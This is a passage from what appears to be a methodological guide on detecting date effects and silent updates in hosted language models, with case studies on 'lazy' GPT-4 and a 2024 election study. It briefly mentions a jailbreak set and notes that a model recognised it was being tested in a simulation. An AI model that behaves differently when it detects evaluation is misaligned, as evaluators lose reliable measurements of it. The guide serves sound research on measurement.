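Both parts of the rise are reasonably clear, but the interaction is not. The date effect could be as high as 5.5 points in March and as low as 2.3 in June, so the data are compatible with no difference between the two months. A significant effect in June but not in March is therefore not enough to conclude that the endpoint started responding to dates between March and June.

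A study with 500 answers per cell would miss a true interaction of 7.5 points about half the time. Detecting it 80 percent of the time would take about 1,050 answers per cell. Researchers can instead reduce the standard error without extra calls by using the same 500 prompts in every cell. They can then calculate the interaction for each prompt and take the standard error from the spread of those 500 values, so that differences in difficulty between prompts cancel out. If the chance of refusal varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 30 points, and the prompts all respond alike to the date and the update, the standard error falls from 3.9 to about 2.8 points.

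The researcher should choose the prompts without looking at the answers in any of the four cells. Zahran and colleagues collected 786 jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to comply with harmful requests, that all worked on Llama-3.2-3B when the stated date was April 26, 2026. Under eight other plausible dates, between 68 and 85 percent still worked. Picking prompts because the model refused them in March under the March date would similarly inflate the refusal rate in that cell relative to the other three.

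Using a single date in each month also leaves it unclear whether the 8 points come from the season or the wording, so each column should contain several neighbouring dates as well as placebo dates. An effect of 8 points would be unusually large for refusals. When Zahran and colleagues gave six downloadable models 100 safe requests that resemble unsafe ones, no date from 2024 to 2026 significantly changed any model's refusal rate. However, 100 requests are too few to rule out an effect of several points.

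### What an interaction would mean

An interaction of 7.5 points would mean that the update made the model respond to the stated date, or respond to it more strongly than before. For instance, the provider may have added a hidden instruction to be cautious about events after the training cutoff, so that a later stated date now leads to more refusals. Equivalently, the update would have raised refusals by 7.5 points more under the June date than under the March date.

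If the date and the update interact, how much of the 15-point rise is attributed to the date depends on how the rise is split. One split gives 8 points and the other gives 0.5. Reporting all four rates is therefore more informative than reporting either split alone.

An interaction can also result from measuring refusal rates in percentage points. If a later date always added 0.5 to the log-odds of refusal, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, it would raise a rate of 5 percent to about 8 percent, but a rate of 30 percent to about 41 percent. An update that moved the baseline from 5 to 30 percent would then appear to increase the date effect by about 8 points, even though the model's sensitivity to dates hadn't changed. This can't explain much of the interaction in the example, because a log-odds shift that adds 0.5 points at 20 percent adds only about 0.6 points at 27 percent. But the interaction is 1.6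 standard errors from zero in log-odds and 1.9 in percentage points, so the evidence for it depends somewhat on the scale.

A hidden date causes a more serious problem. If the provider inserts the real date, the researcher's date matches it in two cells and contradicts it in the other two. If a contradiction itself adds $c$ points to the refusal rate, the interaction is off by $-2c$, because both contradictory cells enter it with a minus sign. The update effect under the March date is too high by $c$, and the date effect in June is too low by $c$. When $c$ is −3, for example, the researcher would find an interaction of 6 points even if the update had not changed the response to dates. The total rise is unaffected because both cells it compares have matching dates.

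A crossed design therefore works best on an endpoint that has passed the check for a hidden date. If there is a hidden date, the researcher can estimate $c$ within a single wave by stating dates a few days before and after the real one. These stated dates contradict the hidden date but have nearly the same meaning. But contradicting the hidden date by three months may have a larger effect than contradicting it by three days.

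### Controls for the remaining explanations

The crossed design holds the prompt fixed but doesn't protect against a bug in the researcher's own code or a disturbance during one wave. Several inexpensive controls help with both problems.

| Control | What it helps rule out | What it can't rule out |
|---|---|---|
| A downloadable model on the researcher's own machine, with a fixed template date | Changes in the prompts, the answer-processing code or the grader | Anything on the provider's side |
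| A dated snapshot called alongside the alias | Changes common to both names, such as a new server program | Changes specific to one name other than its weights |
| Interleaved calls | Server load, short faults and partial rollouts as causes of a date effect | Differences between the waves |
| A change detector running between waves | A large, lasting change that the waves happened to miss | Changes that affect only the study's own topics |

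The local model should give identical answers in March and June, but only if its configuration stays the same. When Zahran and colleagues changed only the batch size, 4.2 percent of answers switched between right and wrong, and a new software library also altered the output. The researcher should therefore freeze the whole installation as well as the weights. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured how much the accuracy of Llama 3.1 (8B) on MMLU varied with its settings. The standard deviation was 0.61 percent of the average for batch size, 0.52 for numerical precision and 0.48 for the type of chip, compared with 0.78 for the date.

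If the local model's text is identical but its refusal rate changes, the grader must have changed. This can easily happen when another hosted model does the grading. Regrading the local and hosted models' saved March answers in June measures the effect directly.

Fixing the date in the template is not always enough. Granite and Mistral include a date only in their default system message, so the date disappears when the researcher writes their own. Adding a system message in June but not in March would remove the date from only the June wave.

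Calling the same downloadable model through a hosting company is not an equivalent control. Qwen3's default template contains no date, but when Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues called the model through OpenRouter with an empty system prompt and no tools, it gave the date as July 10, 2026.

*Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) compares how much answers vary when gpt-4o-mini, called through the API, and Llama 3.1 8B, run locally, each receive the same prompt 20 or 30 times. Because the models also differ in size and training, a difference between them wouldn't isolate the effect of hosting. This problem doesn't arise when a local model serves as a control, because the researcher compares it only with its own earlier answers.

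A snapshot is most useful as a control if the alias points to it in the first wave. Both names should then give the same results in March, which provides a null test. Suppose that by June refusals have risen by 15 points through the alias and by 3 through the snapshot. If shared changes affected both equally, about 12 points are specific to the alias, most likely because it now points to a new model. But a hidden date can affect the two models differently even if both receive it, and running the crossed design on both names tests for this.

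Interleaving means mixing the cells within each wave. The researcher sends each prompt twice, once with the March date and once with the June date, a few seconds apart and in random order, each time in a new conversation. A rollout during the wave then affects the responses for both dates about equally.

*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends keeping an audit set, a fixed sample of items with known properties, such as labels that human annotators agreed on. Researchers rerun it whenever the provider, model version, precision or output settings change, and in long studies also at regular intervals, such as every quarter. The regular runs matter most here, because researchers wouldn't know to rerun the set after an undisclosed update.

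### What to log

Researchers seldom record the date their models received. Zahran and colleagues examined 11 widely used evaluation programs and leaderboards, and none fixed the date by default or recorded it as a separate field. They also read 16 papers that ran models with templates that insert the date. Thirteen named the type of chip, but none reported which date the prompt contained.

The time of the run is no substitute. In the Open LLM Leaderboard's saved prompts for Llama-3.2-3B, the stated date is July 26, 2024, although the run took place on September 27. The template had fallen back on its default date. For each request, researchers should therefore save:

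- the complete request, including the system message, the tools, the settings and every date in the text
- the UTC time when the request was sent and when the answer arrived
- the model name requested, the name returned, and any configuration code or request number
- the company that served the model, if a router chose it
- the number of input, reused, reasoning and output tokens
- the raw answer, the reason it ended, and the logprobs if available

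For each wave, they should also save:

- the answers to the hidden-date check
- the random order of the cells
- the grader's version, instructions and stated date
- copies of the provider's changelog and model page
- for a local model, the finished prompt after the template, the template and weight files, the library versions, the chip, the precision, the batch size and the seed

Most of this takes little storage and can't be reconstructed later.

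### Dates that the model doubts

If a prompt sent in March gives the date as June 10, a model without a hidden date or a search tool has no direct way to know that this date is in the future. If its training data ended the previous autumn, March and June are both plausible current dates, so a three-month gap will rarely cause trouble.

More distant dates can cause the behaviour the study measures. Zahran and colleagues tested safe requests under dates in 1941, 1963 and the far future. Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate rose from 9 percent to between 24 and 31 percent, and Llama-3.2-3B's rose from 6 percent to about 20 percent. Responses often included doubts about the date, and one noted that the model's knowledge ended in December 2023 while the current year was 3846. A researcher who used such a date to magnify a small effect would instead measure the model's reaction to an implausible date.

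Zahran and colleagues also varied the stated date and the stated training cutoff separately on Llama-3.2-3B. The model's template prints the cutoff directly above the date, so a prompt dated 1941 or 1963 contradicts itself by placing the present before the end of the model's training. Moving the cutoff to before the stated date removed most of the accuracy loss these dates had caused. But moving it to the year 3000, which leaves the contradiction in place, also removed 40 to 61 percent of the loss, so the contradiction can't be the whole explanation.

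The other danger is that the model recognises that it is being tested, as gpt-5-mini did in Andon Labs' simulation. The researcher can check for this by counting how many answers in each cell mention the date, and by reading the model's reasoning where the provider makes it available. A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so a low count is only weak evidence that it did not.

Researchers should keep the answers that question the date, and report how many there are alongside the result for all answers. If 10 percent of the answers under the June date question it and none under the March date do, deleting them leaves two groups of prompts that are no longer comparable.

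A cell with no date shows how the model behaves without one, but it is not a neutral baseline. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues removed the date, each model's accuracy was within its range across the dates of 2024. The model may also respond as if it had been given a particular date.

### Date and time since release

If a model refuses more often as the stated date advances, it might be responding to the date itself or to the time since its release or training cutoff. Changing the date can't separate these for a single model, because moving the date forward a month also adds a month to the time since release.

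Sociologists and epidemiologists face the same problem when they study people. They try to separate the effects of age, calendar period and cohort (year of birth), but age always equals period minus cohort. *Analyzing Age-Period-Cohort Data* (Fosse and Winship, 2019) reviews these attempts. For a language model, time since release corresponds to age, the stated date to period, and the release date to cohort.

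Let $\alpha$, $\pi$ and $\gamma$ be the effects of a one-month increase in time since release, stated date and release date, respectively. Following a single model over different stated dates reveals only the sum $\alpha+\pi$. A rise of 1 point per month could come entirely from the stated date, entirely from time since release, or from both, with $\pi=3$ and $\alpha=-2$.

Testing models with different release dates under the same stated date adds a second measurement, $\gamma-\alpha$, but two measurements still don't determine three unknowns. Fosse and Winship show that adding any number $\nu$ to $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ and subtracting it from $\pi$ leaves every prediction the same. *Systematic simulation of age-period-cohort analysis* (2023) derives the same result and concludes that the linear parts of the three effects are mixed together in the data.

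For example, suppose that refusals rise by 1 point per month in every model, and that older and newer models refuse equally often under the same stated date. The stated date alone could cause the whole increase. But the refusal rates would be exactly the same if, instead, each model's refusals rose by 1 point for every month since its release, and developers made each new model start 1 point higher for every month later it came out.

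Several release dates are still necessary because they allow a defensible assumption. Fosse and Winship recommend setting bounds on one of the effects rather than guessing its exact value. If the trend across releases in the example lies between −0.5 and 0.5 points per month, so does the effect of time since release, and the calendar effect lies between 0.5 and 1.5. The calendar would then account for at least half of the increase.

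Nonlinear changes are easier than linear trends to attribute to either the calendar date or the time since a model's release. The calendar date most naturally explains a jump in every model's refusals under stated dates from January 1, 2027 onwards, whereas time since release most naturally explains a jump that comes twelve months after each model's own release.

Release effects may also be irregular. *The Moving Target* (2026) compares successive releases in four families of downloadable models, Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma, on the same 200 questions about trustworthiness. Neighbouring releases differed by an average of 6.4 to 9.4 points, depending on the analysis. If such differences scatter releases around any trend with a standard deviation of 6 points, a trend estimated from three models released at six-month intervals would have a standard error of about 0.7 points per month. That is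 too imprecise to reveal much about an effect of 1 point per month, so a researcher would need many more models or a longer span of releases.

*The Age-Period-Cohort-Interaction Model for Describing and Investigating Inter-Cohort Deviations* (2019) raises a more basic objection. It treats a cohort effect as an interaction between age and period, rather than as an independent quantity added to their effects. The objection is plausible for language models too, since each release has its own weights and may respond to dates differently. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found no tendency for dates that raised one model's accuracy to raise another's, so there may be no calendar effect common to all models.

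With a local model, a researcher can at least change the stated cutoff while keeping the stated date fixed, as Zahran and colleagues did. This tests whether the model responds to the gap between the two dates in its prompt, but it doesn't change how long ago training actually ended.

### Comparing calls across midnight

If an endpoint inserts a date that the researcher can't override, the researcher can still compare calls sent just before and just after the date changes at midnight. The date advances by one day, while on most nights the weights and the other instructions stay the same.

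This is most useful when an important date is approaching, such as January 1 or the day a new law takes effect. The researcher sends the same prompts in the half hours before and after midnight, in random order, and calculates the jump in the refusal rate. The hidden-date check should confirm which time zone the endpoint uses. Leaving out the minute on either side of midnight is also sensible, because the provider's servers may not all change the date at the same moment.

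A jump at midnight could also come from a deployment, a backup or another job that the provider schedules for that time. Ordinary nights serve as controls for these. If $J_{\text{special}}$ is the jump on the important night and $\bar J_{\text{ordinary}}$ is the average jump on other nights, the estimate is

$$J_{\text{special}}-\bar J_{\text{ordinary}}$$

Economists call this a difference in discontinuities. *Difference-in-Discontinuities* (Picchetti, Pinto and Shinoki, 2024) works out the theory and applies it to a study of Italian towns. Italy relaxed a fiscal rule for towns on one side of a population threshold, but the mayor's salary also changed at that threshold, so comparing towns on the two sides would mix both effects. Subtracting the gap between them from before the fiscal rule changed removes the salary effect, provided that effect stayed constant over time.

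The corresponding assumption for an endpoint is that scheduled jobs affect it equally on the important night and on ordinary ones. This is doubtful at New Year, when traffic is unusual and a company may suspend its deployments or introduce new prices and limits. If the same provider offers a model that receives no date, calling it on the same night helps detect such disturbances. So does repeating the comparison at midnight in the provider's home time zone, if the inserted date uses UTC and doesn't change at that hour.

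The ordinary nights also show how large a jump must be to stand out. With 500 calls on each side of midnight and a refusal rate near 27 percent, sampling noise gives the nightly jumps a standard deviation of 2.8 points. If scheduled jobs and the wording of each new date add variation with a standard deviation of 2 points, the total standard deviation is 3.4 points. With 14 ordinary nights for comparison, the special jump would then have to differ from their average by nearly 8 points to be significant. Even with unlimited calls, it would have to differ by about 4.5 points.

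More of the date's text changes at New Year than on an ordinary night. The ends of other months are better controls for this change in wording than ordinary nights, because the month changes as well as the day, though the year stays the same.

In the nearest published case, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues ran GPT-5.1 for a week and compared whole days. Running the same questions shortly before and after each midnight would have left much less time for a change on OpenAI's side.

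A comparison across midnight can detect only abrupt effects. If an advancing date raised refusals steadily by 8 points between March 10 and June 10, each midnight would contribute less than 0.1 point. Detecting a jump that small on a single night would take about four million calls on each side of midnight. Subtracting the change seen on ordinary nights would remove the effect, because the same small rise occurs on those nights too.

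## Diagnosing a series that has already been collected

Many researchers notice a shift only after collecting months of answers, when it is too late to vary the stated date in the earlier waves. They can still use the saved records to rule out several explanations, and sometimes they can recover a missing comparison by rerunning the old prompts.

### The order of questions

Before looking for a cause, the researcher should check that the shift is larger than the variation seen in a null test. If nobody ran a null test, the researcher can compare the latest week-to-week change with those in the earlier, stable part of the series. This needs a fairly long series, because with only four earlier changes, the latest would be the largest 20% of the time by chance alone.

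The next step is to check whether the input contained a date. The saved requests will show any date in the prompt, the template or the search results. A hidden date is harder to establish, because asking the endpoint for the date now shows only what it receives now. But if a model's old answers said "as of March 2026" in March and "as of June 2026" in June, and the saved requests contained neither date, the model probably received a hidden one. Answers that never mention a date are little evidence either way.

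The next step is to check for changes on the researcher's side, because new scoring rules, client software or prompts can all look like a change in the model. Rescoring every saved answer with one version of the grader shows whether scoring changes affected the results, and comparing the saved requests character by character shows whether the prompts changed. Time limits also need checking, because a slower server can lower a model's score even if its answers are just as good. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues count an answer as wrong if it takes more than five minutes, and Kimi K2.6 exceeded that limit 8 percent of the time.

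The records should also show which model version produced each answer. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes the fall in GPT-4's coding score as happening without a version change, but Chen and colleagues measured it by comparing two separately named versions.

The next step is to check when the shift happened and whether other endpoints shifted at the same time. A shift in one alias suggests a new model behind it, while a shift in all of one company's models suggests a change to its shared servers or instructions. If several companies' models shift on the same day, the first thing to check is the researcher's own software, since it is the most obvious thing they have in common, though the date or the day's news could also be responsible. A shift in only one model does not rule out a date effect, because models respond to dates differently.

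### What the timing suggests

| Pattern | What it suggests | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| A step at an arbitrary hour | An update to the model, its instructions or its servers | New client code, a new grader |
| A step at a calendar boundary, such as midnight UTC on January 1 | A response to the date | A scheduled deployment, a date bug in the researcher's script |
| A gradual slope | A response to the advancing date | A staged rollout, an answer key that goes out of date |
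| A repeating cycle | Server load, or a response to the day of the week | The study's own schedule, time limits that matter only at busy hours |
| Two kinds of answer for a limited period | A partial rollout or a routing fault | Two copies of the script with different settings |

A daily series can't distinguish the first two patterns. GardenBench's runs start at 2 a.m. Eastern time, which is 6 or 7 a.m. UTC depending on the season. Both a UTC midnight and an American working day therefore fall between any two consecutive runs, so a step could come from the new date or from something an engineer deployed that afternoon. Hourly calls would separate the two, even with only a few prompts each time.

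Scores can slope even if the endpoint keeps giving the same answers. If the study asks who leads each of 50 countries and grades against the current officeholders, a model with fixed weights will slowly lose points as governments change. The researcher can check for this by grading all the answers against the facts as they stood on a single date.

A cycle in server load doesn't always affect the results. *Agents of Discovery* (2025) ran the same GPT-4.1 task on five days, including a weekend. The model responded faster at the weekend, presumably because fewer people were using it, but average performance stayed relatively stable. These averages cover only successful runs, and five runs failed on Monday and four on Wednesday, so a researcher looking for a cycle should plot failures as well. Tschisgale and Wulff suggest comparing hosted models with local ones, which have no shared load. If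 load causes the cycle, it should be weak or absent in the local models.

A period in which a model gives a mixture of two kinds of answer is easiest to interpret after it has ended. *Test Before You Deploy* distinguishes temporary, reversible fluctuations from silent updates that can change behaviour permanently. If the series stops while the answers are still mixed, it can't show which of these occurred.

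### Finding the date of a change

*Change-point analysis* estimates when a series changed. In its simplest form, the researcher splits $n$ daily averages after day $k$ and calculates

$$Z_k=\frac{\left|\bar x_{\text{after}}-\bar x_{\text{before}}\right|}{s\sqrt{\frac1k+\frac1{n-k}}}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the daily averages around their own side's mean. The researcher does this for every possible $k$, and the split with the largest $Z_k$ is the estimated date of the change. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the version for live monitoring, which raises an alarm as data arrive and has to balance false alarms against delay in detecting a real change.

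A common mistake is to find the date this way and then test it as though it had been fixed in advance. A $Z_k$ above 1.96 is significant at the 5 percent level for a date fixed in advance, but the largest of many values is often above 1.96 in pure noise. With 100 independent daily averages and every split from day 15 to day 85 as a candidate, this happens about a third of the time, by a rough calculation, and the 5 percent threshold for the largest value should be about 2.9.

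A permutation test can set the right threshold if it repeats the search. The researcher shuffles the days, finds the best split again and records its $Z_k$, repeating this a thousand times. If neighbouring days tend to resemble each other, shuffling whole weeks is safer, because shuffling individual days would destroy the resemblance and make ordinary drift look significant.

The estimated jump is also likely to be too large, since the search favours dates on which noise exaggerated it. The researcher can use half of the prompts to find the date and the other half to measure the jump. This removes the bias caused by random variation in individual answers, but a week of server problems would affect both halves.

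Looking for a cause after finding the date of a change creates a similar problem. If a provider posts changelog entries at random times, averaging one a week, about half of all dates will fall within two days of an entry. A match is more convincing if the entry names the affected model and describes an update that would be expected to change the answers in the way observed.

### Running the old prompts again

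The most useful repair is to send the old prompts to the same dated snapshot again, with both the old stated date and today's. This supplies part of the missing crossed design. The researcher should randomise the order of the two dates and use the original client code and grader.

| Rerun with the March date | Rerun with today's date | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the March answers | Differs from them | The snapshot responds to the date |
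| Matches the March answers | Matches them too | No lasting change and no response to these dates |
| Differs from the March answers | Matches the other rerun | A lasting change since March, but no response to these dates |
| Differs from the March answers | Differs from the other rerun | A lasting change since March and a response to the date |

If the shift appeared in June, the rerun should also include the June date. If a snapshot reproduces the June answers when given that date, an update isn't needed to explain them. If neither the date nor the rerun makes any difference, the June shift probably came from a temporary fault, the researcher's software or a different model behind an alias. "Matches" in the table means that any difference is too small to matter, and establishing that requires enough answers.

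If a study used an alias, researchers have to rerun the snapshot that the alias pointed to in March, because the alias may now point to a different one. If the provider still serves the June snapshot too, running each snapshot with both dates allows a direct comparison of how the two models respond to the date.

The repair is impossible once the snapshot is retired, because testing its successor shows only how the successor responds. Researchers had more than a year to test the March 2023 version of GPT-4, which OpenAI kept available until at least summer 2024, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI looks into complaints about "lazy" ChatGPT with GPT-4*. Anyone who finds an unexplained shift should therefore check the snapshot's retirement date first.

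If the provider injects today's date and the researcher can't remove it, a rerun with the March date gives the model two conflicting dates. If the answers differ from those collected in March, the cause could be an update, today's date or the conflict between the two dates.

### The "lazy" GPT-4 of late 2023

The complaints behind Lynch's winter-break test are a good case for this procedure. In late 2023, users reported that GPT-4 in ChatGPT gave incomplete answers or told them to do the work themselves. Most of the evidence consisted of impressions. According to CIO Dive, Wharton professor Ethan Mollick wrote in November that his "anecdotal testing" suggested the complaints might be true. Without repeated answers to the same prompts, nobody could compare the shift with ordinary variation. Publicity may also have led more users to notice and report answers they would have ignored before.

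OpenAI (2023) replied from ChatGPT's account on December 8 that it had not updated the model since November 11 and that the laziness was not intentional. It clarified in a later post, quoted by Search Engine Roundtable, that the model had not "somehow changed itself" since that date. It wrote that responses to only some prompts might have become worse, and that customers and employees could take a long time to notice.

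If OpenAI's account is accurate, the model's weights did not change between November 11 and December 8, but the November 11 update itself could still be the cause. The model could have become lazier that day and users could have taken a few weeks to notice, which would be consistent with everything OpenAI wrote. OpenAI also said that separate training runs on the same data can produce models with noticeably different refusal behaviour, so an update could have made the model lazier unintentionally. The December 8 post mentions only the model, so hidden instructions or serving could also have changed.

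The seasonal explanation required the model to have access to the current date. System prompts that users extracted from ChatGPT around that time included the date, so the explanation was at least possible. The date in the prompt also changed every day during a period when, by OpenAI's account, the weights stayed the same.

The timing of the complaints gives some support to the November update as the cause. Mollick wrote before December, and The Decoder traces complaints about GPT-4's performance back to the summer, when OpenAI moved from the March version to the June one. Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?* reports that other users noticed refusals after Thanksgiving. Thanksgiving fell 12 days after the update and opens the American holiday season, so those reports fit both explanations. Semafor adds that shorter answers save OpenAI money, which is a possible motive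 for a change but not evidence of one.

Saved answers to a fixed set of ChatGPT prompts could have settled much of this. An abrupt change in the answers on November 11 would have pointed to the update. If they had instead worsened between mid-November and mid-December, new weights would have been an unlikely cause and the date a stronger candidate. Researchers could then have tested the date through the API by giving GPT-4 Turbo ChatGPT's system prompt with dates in May, November and December, provided they avoided the weaknesses of Lynch's design. Even so, the API might not have served exactly the same model as ChatGPT, so the best evidence was probably in OpenAI's logs.

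The end of the episode didn't separate the explanations either. In February 2024, *Sam Altman says ChatGPT ‘should now be much less lazy!’* (Nagpaul, 2024) reported that OpenAI's chief executive said the problem had eased. The holidays were over by then, so an improvement would fit both a repair and a seasonal recovery.

### The 2024 election study

A much better record exists for the following year. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, queried 12 models almost daily from July 23 to November 12, 2024. They wrote 573 questions, asked each in 22 variations, and added 32 unrelated questions from standard benchmarks. Eight models had no internet access, three were versions of models in that group with a search tool, and one was a Perplexity model with built-in search.

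The researchers separated questions whose answers should stay the same, such as how the Electoral College works, from questions whose answers could change with events, such as who will win. A shift in the answers to the stable questions should then indicate a change in the model. This is a useful control for news, but it can't isolate a response to the date, which could affect both groups. The researchers also didn't vary the stated date. The printed questions and variations give no current date, though many mention 2024, and the answers show little sign of a hidden one. In mid-September, Gemini with search still described the November election as "a long way off".

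Cen and colleagues used aliases for OpenAI and Google models, to follow the version that users were getting, but used dated snapshots for Anthropic models, including the June 20 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

To find changes, the study converted each answer into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and plotted its distance from the average embedding for the same question over the whole study. This measure can miss a change around September 17, the midpoint of the study. If a share $f$ of the days comes after a small, lasting change, the distance is proportional to $f^2$ before the change and $(1-f)^2$ after it. The two are equal when $f$ is one half, so the graph would show almost no step. Measuring the distance from the average embedding from the first two weeks would avoid this.

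The graphs show steps on September 3, September 24 and October 2. A model change convincingly explains the last one. OpenAI moved the gpt-4o alias from its May snapshot to its August one between October 2 and 3, and the step appears only in GPT-4o's answers.

The step on September 3 appears in several Claude and GPT models but not in Gemini. Cen and colleagues found no clear cause. They suggest that companies may adjust safeguards in response to election events, and this step affected questions about predictions and exit polls more than questions about the election process. But two companies would have had to make such a change on the same day, so the study's own software may have caused the step. A footnote records that the study switched to a different Perplexity model on September 3, which suggests that someone was editing the code around then. GPT-4o's step appeared when the researchers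 called the model directly but not in the version with search, which ran through different software, and new weights should normally have affected both.

None of this proves that the researchers caused the step. Gemini was noisier than the other models, which could have hidden a shift. The search version's answers were often incomplete because the researchers had cut off every answer at 128 tokens to save money, and models with search often used up the limit summarising the question. They think the limit made many answers look artificially alike. It could also explain a step in GPT-4o's search version around October 11, when the number of incomplete answers rose.

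The September 24 step is also unexplained. In Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it was a set of mild wording changes that persisted across questions. Cen and colleagues think it may reflect internal changes that affected election answers. New serving software could also have caused it through a lasting change in rounding. They considered the smaller daily fluctuations unexplained because the temperature was 0, but rounding that depends on server traffic could produce those.

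When the researchers in the study combined all questions of each type, the distances rose and fell every seven days. This happened because they asked the models about their policies and behaviour only once a week, which changed the mix of questions on that day.

The answers are public, so other researchers can test the September 3 step further. They could recalculate the distances from a fixed reference, leave out answers that reached the token limit, and check whether the step appears in all 22 variations of a question. If the project kept its code history and raw requests, comparing those from September 2 and 4 would show directly whether the models received the same text.
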